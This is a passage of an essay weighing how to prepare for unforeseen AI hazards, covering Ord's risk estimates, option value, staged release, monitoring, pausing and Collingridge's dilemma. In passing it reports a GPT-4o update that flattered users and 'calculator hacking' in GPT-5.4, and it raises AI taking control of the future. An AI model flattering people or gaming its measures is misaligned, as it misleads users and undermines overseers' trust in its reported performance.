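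The symmetry argument does work against anyone who would ban a technology merely because it might have unforeseen effects. Noah Smith, in *My thoughts on AI safety*, recalls the writer Gregory Benford's joke advice, "Never do anything for the first time." Smith points out that people can imagine unforeseen catastrophes from video games, which might stop us reproducing, and even from universal literacy and lower child mortality. Caution can also do harm. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Alexander quotes in *Kelly Bets On Civilization*, often thinks of the campaigners who fought nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s and were certain they were saving the world. Coal and gas plants generated much of the electricity that the missing reactors would have supplied.

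One reply to the symmetry argument is that some harms are irreversible. Alexander's title refers to the Kelly criterion, a rule for how much of one's money to stake on a favourable bet that can be repeated. For a bet that doubles the stake with probability p and otherwise loses it, the rule is to stake a fraction 2p − 1 of one's money, so a gambler with a 75 percent chance of winning should stake half. Someone who stakes everything ten times in a row will on average end with 58 times the original sum, but that average comes from a 6 percent chance of having 1,024 times as much and a 94 percent chance of having nothing. By this reasoning, new technologies can be excellent bets and still not be worth staking a civilisation on.

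The reply assumes that AI could cause a catastrophe from which humanity can't recover, which Cowen's side doubts, and that delay wouldn't cause irreversible harm of the same kind. But people who die waiting for a cure are also lost permanently, and if AI could prevent some other catastrophe, delay might be fatal too.

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that keeping options open has value even when harms and benefits are symmetrical, such as when a technology is equally likely to bring $10 billion of benefit or $10 billion of harm.

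- Releasing it now, with no way back, is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 10 = $0 on average.
- Waiting a year costs $1 billion of the benefit but reveals which case is true. It is worth 0.5 × 9 = $4.5 billion, because nobody releases the harmful version.
- Releasing it now and withdrawing it if it proves harmful, after $1 billion of damage, is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = $4.5 billion.

So the advantage comes from being able to change course, and in this example a reversible release is as good as waiting. Waiting adds no value if nobody learns anything in the meantime. This is a serious problem for unknown unknowns, because people often discover them only by using the technology.

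The remaining reply is that a complex system can fail in far more ways than it can improve. Changing a random character in a working computer program will usually break it or do nothing, and will very rarely make it better. This argument depends on society being well adjusted already and on AI's unforeseen effects being more or less random, and neither is quite true. People choose inventions because they expect them to help, and they keep the accidental benefits and try to correct the accidental harms. Cowen uses almost the same observation for the opposite purpose, arguing that if disasters are easy to describe, people will overestimate how likely they are. Both arguments could be right, because how easily people can imagine an outcome differs from how likely it is.

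History seems to favour the optimists, as most people would rather live with modern technology than without it. But that record is better evidence about harms that leave survivors than about extinction, because no human could ever have observed an extinction rate other than zero. This weakens the argument in *Red teaming existential risk from AI* that estimates of the threat should start from zero, the rate at which humanity has gone extinct so far.

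### Putting a number on the unforeseen

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance over the next hundred years of an existential catastrophe, meaning one that kills everyone or permanently destroys humanity's prospects. He estimated the risk from unforeseen human-made causes separately, at 1 in 30. Michael Dickens's *The Importance of Unknown Existential Risks* (2020) reproduces these estimates and Ord's thought experiment about which existential risks scientists in 1930 would have listed.

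| Cause | Ord's estimate | On a list from 1930? |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet | 1 in 1,000,000 | Possibly |
| Supervolcano | 1 in 10,000 | Possibly |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | No. Physicists discovered fission in 1938. |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | Unlikely. Scientists widely recognised the danger only in the 1980s. |
| Engineered pandemic | 1 in 30 | No. Genetic engineering dates from the 1960s. |
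| AI that people fail to align | 1 in 10 | No. Serious discussion began in the 1950s. |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 | – |

Dickens noticed that the risks people discovered most recently are also the ones estimated to be the largest. Natural risks look tiny, those of the twentieth century look larger, and those from future technologies look larger still. If the trend continues, the worst risks may be ones nobody has thought of. Some could already be possible. The world had nuclear weapons for almost forty years before scientists realised, in the early 1980s, that smoke from burning cities might cause a nuclear winter. Others will depend on technology that doesn't exist yet, and thinking harder today probably won't reveal them. Dickens was no more than 50 percent confident in the argument.

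The main weakness of this argument is that the trend towards larger risks comes from one philosopher's judgments, not from a record of catastrophes. Newer risks might look larger only because people estimate them badly. Humanity has survived asteroids for about 2,000 centuries, which is strong evidence that fatal ones are rare, but we have no such record for engineered viruses. If people start with a high guess and lower it as evidence comes in, the newest risk will always look worst, even when all are equally small. Dickens doesn't find this objection compelling, because the distant past is a poor guide to a world with modern weapons, and because the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war more than once. This is a good answer for nuclear war, where there are near misses to study, but a weaker one for hazards nobody has identified, because nobody could recognise a near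 miss.

Dickens takes another objection more seriously, that AI may matter more than anything still undiscovered. An AI more capable than people could take control of the future from them or, if it were friendly, deal with most of the other risks. Ord kept his estimate to 1 in 30 mainly because he expected people to be much better at guarding against such catastrophes by the time new ones became possible.

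One could also try to correct a list of risks for what such lists usually miss. Suppose the risks on a list add up to 4 percent, and past lists covered two-thirds of the total risk. The corrected figure is 4 ÷ ⅔ = 6 percent, of which 2 points belong to risks nobody has listed. This correction requires an estimate of the share that past lists covered. For this, one can use Ord's estimates in place of the true sizes of the risks he names, leaving out his two catch-all categories.

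| Past list | Share of Ord's named risk it caught | 4 percent becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1985, including AI | nearly all | about 4 percent |
| 1985, without AI | 27 percent | 15 percent |
| 1930, natural risks only | 0.15 percent | over 2,700 percent |

The last figure is impossible, so the method fails when the past list is bad enough. The other two differ only in whether an imaginary committee in 1985 would have mentioned AI. A well-read member might have mentioned it, since the statistician I. J. Good had written about an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. Even the shares are too favourable to the old lists, because they compare those lists only with risks known today. The Good-Turing estimate of missing mass would not work either, since it needs a sample of events and no existential catastrophe has occurred.

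Few other people have estimated the probability of unknown risks. Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong gave "unknown consequences" 0.1 percent in 2015, about a thirtieth of Ord's figure. Apart from AI, which they put between 0 and 10 percent, their other estimates were also much lower than Ord's, so the figure for unknown consequences was still about three times the rest combined. Both sets of estimates suggest that unknown risks deserve a large share of our concern, but they differ greatly on how much concern is warranted overall.

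A higher estimate of the risk wouldn't necessarily justify more spending. Dickens cites the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who showed that under some assumptions a greater danger makes prevention less worthwhile. Suppose humanity faces the same chance of extinction every century, and some project would permanently halve it. If the chance is 10 percent, humanity can expect about 10 more centuries and the project adds another 10, while at 1 percent it can expect about 100 and the project adds another 100. Dickens doubts that one investment can permanently reduce a risk, and suspects that large risks are easier to reduce, which would weaken or reverse the result.

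### Precautions that need no list

Some precautions help with a hazard whatever it turns out to be, so nobody has to settle the numbers before adopting them.

| Precaution | How it helps with an unlisted hazard | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible steps | A company can withdraw an update without understanding what is wrong with it. | People have downloaded the model, or have come to depend on it. |
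| Staged release | Few people are exposed at first. | The harm is slow, or appears only when millions use the model. |
| Monitoring | Odd patterns can show up before anyone has a name for them. | Nobody sees that the pattern is harmful. |
| Incident reporting | One company's surprise becomes a known hazard for the rest. | Victims don't connect the harm with AI, or companies keep quiet. |
| Spare capacity | Extra hospital beds and backup systems help in most emergencies. | The harm is too large, or budgets shrink in quiet years. |

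The GPT-4o update shows how much these precautions depend on one another. Staged release gave no protection because OpenAI wasn't measuring flattery, but the company could still withdraw the update. It couldn't have done so if the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, had already been on other people's computers.

Staged release also makes it easy to trust a run of good results too much. A bridge that has carried lorries of 10, 20 and 30 tonnes may still collapse under one of 40 tonnes. Releasing an AI system in stages protects people only from harms that are small when they first appear.

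Laws that classify AI by risk are poorly suited to unforeseen hazards. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, argues that some AI technologies pose deep uncertainties more than risks, because nobody can calculate either the probability or the damage. The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to estimate the dangers of its intended use and of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which by definition excludes unforeseeable dangers. But once a system is on sale, authorities also monitor the market, the organisations using it must report serious incidents, and a substantial change requires a new assessment. Fry would like regulators to build on these more responsive measures and combine several kinds of rule.

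Dickens similarly concludes that unknown existential risks are a reason to spend more on making civilisation robust and less on particular threats. He also sees why people might not do this, because they have a much better idea of how to work on a threat they can name.

### Pausing, resilience and Collingridge's dilemma

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for resilience in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations take a long time to rebuild their work around a new tool. They think this leaves time to notice problems and respond. They therefore want governments to collect better evidence, protect whistleblowers, require incident reports and strengthen the defences that attackers must get past whatever tools they use. They oppose trying to keep powerful models in a few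 hands. They argue that such limits are hard to enforce and would concentrate power and create single points of failure, so one leak or bad decision could do more damage.

Much of this approach would be worthwhile under almost any view of AI. Its weak point is the assumption that the first serious surprise will be small or slow enough for people to recover and learn from it. People have taken up AI faster than they took up electricity, although asking a chatbot for a recipe is very different from letting an agent run a power grid.

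People who want to pause AI or limit its capabilities, the best known of whom are Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, doubt that humanity will survive the first surprise. According to *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026), the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who turned to AI safety after winning a Fields Medal in 2026, also thinks that something like an international treaty to slow AI would do far more for safety than mathematicians' research could. A pause doesn't require a list of hazards, because it holds back the capabilities that unlisted hazards would come from. But it only gives people time, so it is worthwhile only if they use that time to learn something or build safeguards, and if the least cautious developers stop too.

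In a March 2026 column for The Free Press, Tyler Cowen granted that slowing AI is tempting for the government but argued that America's enemies will not do it. *What if we just didn't build AGI?* objects that people treat the arrival of human-level AI as a given when it is a choice. Each side has a point, since developers who believe nobody else will stop have a reason to continue. Monitoring could weaken that belief. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* (2026) describes a June proposal for a mechanism to enforce and monitor an optional pause, but regards it as a feeble response to the danger. Leopold Aschenbrenner, in *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, rejects both shutting AI down and simply going ahead, and calls for a crash programme of alignment research modelled on the one that produced COVID-19 vaccines. Such a programme would help with unknown unknowns only if the researchers also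 looked for problems outside its plan.

Both resilience and pausing run into a dilemma that David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can easily change it but don't yet know what needs changing. By the time they know, it has become so embedded in the economy that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge's example was a British royal commission that, in the early days of the motor car, thought the most serious problem was dust from the roads.

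Pausing AI now would mean acting while it is still fairly easy to control, but people may prepare for the wrong problems. Relying on resilience allows more time to learn about the real problems, but by then hospitals and banks may be unable to run without the systems that cause them. Collingridge recommended choosing technologies that are easy to correct, keeping alternatives available and watching for mistakes, rather than counting on better forecasting. For AI, that might mean a hospital keeping enough trained staff to work without its diagnostic system for a month. This would be expensive, and managers would be under pressure to cut it after every year without a failure.

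Companies could also agree on how to respond to surprises while agreement is still easy. A company could promise that if any kind of misbehaviour occurs at more than ten times its forecast rate, as calculator hacking did in GPT-5.4, it will stop expanding the model's use until it has found out why. The promise wouldn't name a specific hazard, and outsiders could check whether the company kept it if the company published its forecasts. It would miss any kind of misbehaviour that nobody was counting.

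### The objection from documented harms

Some critics think attention to unforeseen disasters comes at the expense of people AI is already hurting. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, argues that AI is causing harm now and poses many real risks, and that a constant focus on the end of the world has made matters worse. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* asks whether governments with limited resources should divert effort to risks that nobody can quantify accurately, given how unreliable forecasts become beyond about five years.

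This objection is stronger when the risk is extinction. Gowers notes that if mathematicians could cut that risk by 0.1 percentage points, the expected number of lives saved would be more than eight million. But nobody can measure so small a change in a probability on which expert estimates differ by more than a factor of ten. Anyone can therefore claim such a reduction for a favourite project, and on paper it will look better than almost any programme against a harm such as deepfake fraud, whose victims an agency can count. Gowers makes the more modest argument that he doesn't know how worried to be, but the stakes are high enough that more people should think seriously about the risk.

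In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain that tested whether worry about one kind of harm crowds out worry about the other. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about it but didn't reduce their concern about AI's immediate harms, which remained the greater worry. Olle Häggström, in *Why we need to curb the reckless race toward superintelligence*, makes the opposite complaint to Marcus's, that the media, the public and policymakers have paid very little attention to catastrophic risk.

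The experiments measured opinions, though, and a parliament doesn't have time to address every public worry. Current and hypothetical dangers also compete for money and staff. An agency with ten inspectors that assigns four to hypothetical dangers has six left for current problems such as biased hiring software. The conflict is smallest for precautions that help with both. A system that collects reports of today's frauds and wrongful arrests would probably also receive the first reports of an unfamiliar harm, provided that somebody reads the ones that don't fit any category.
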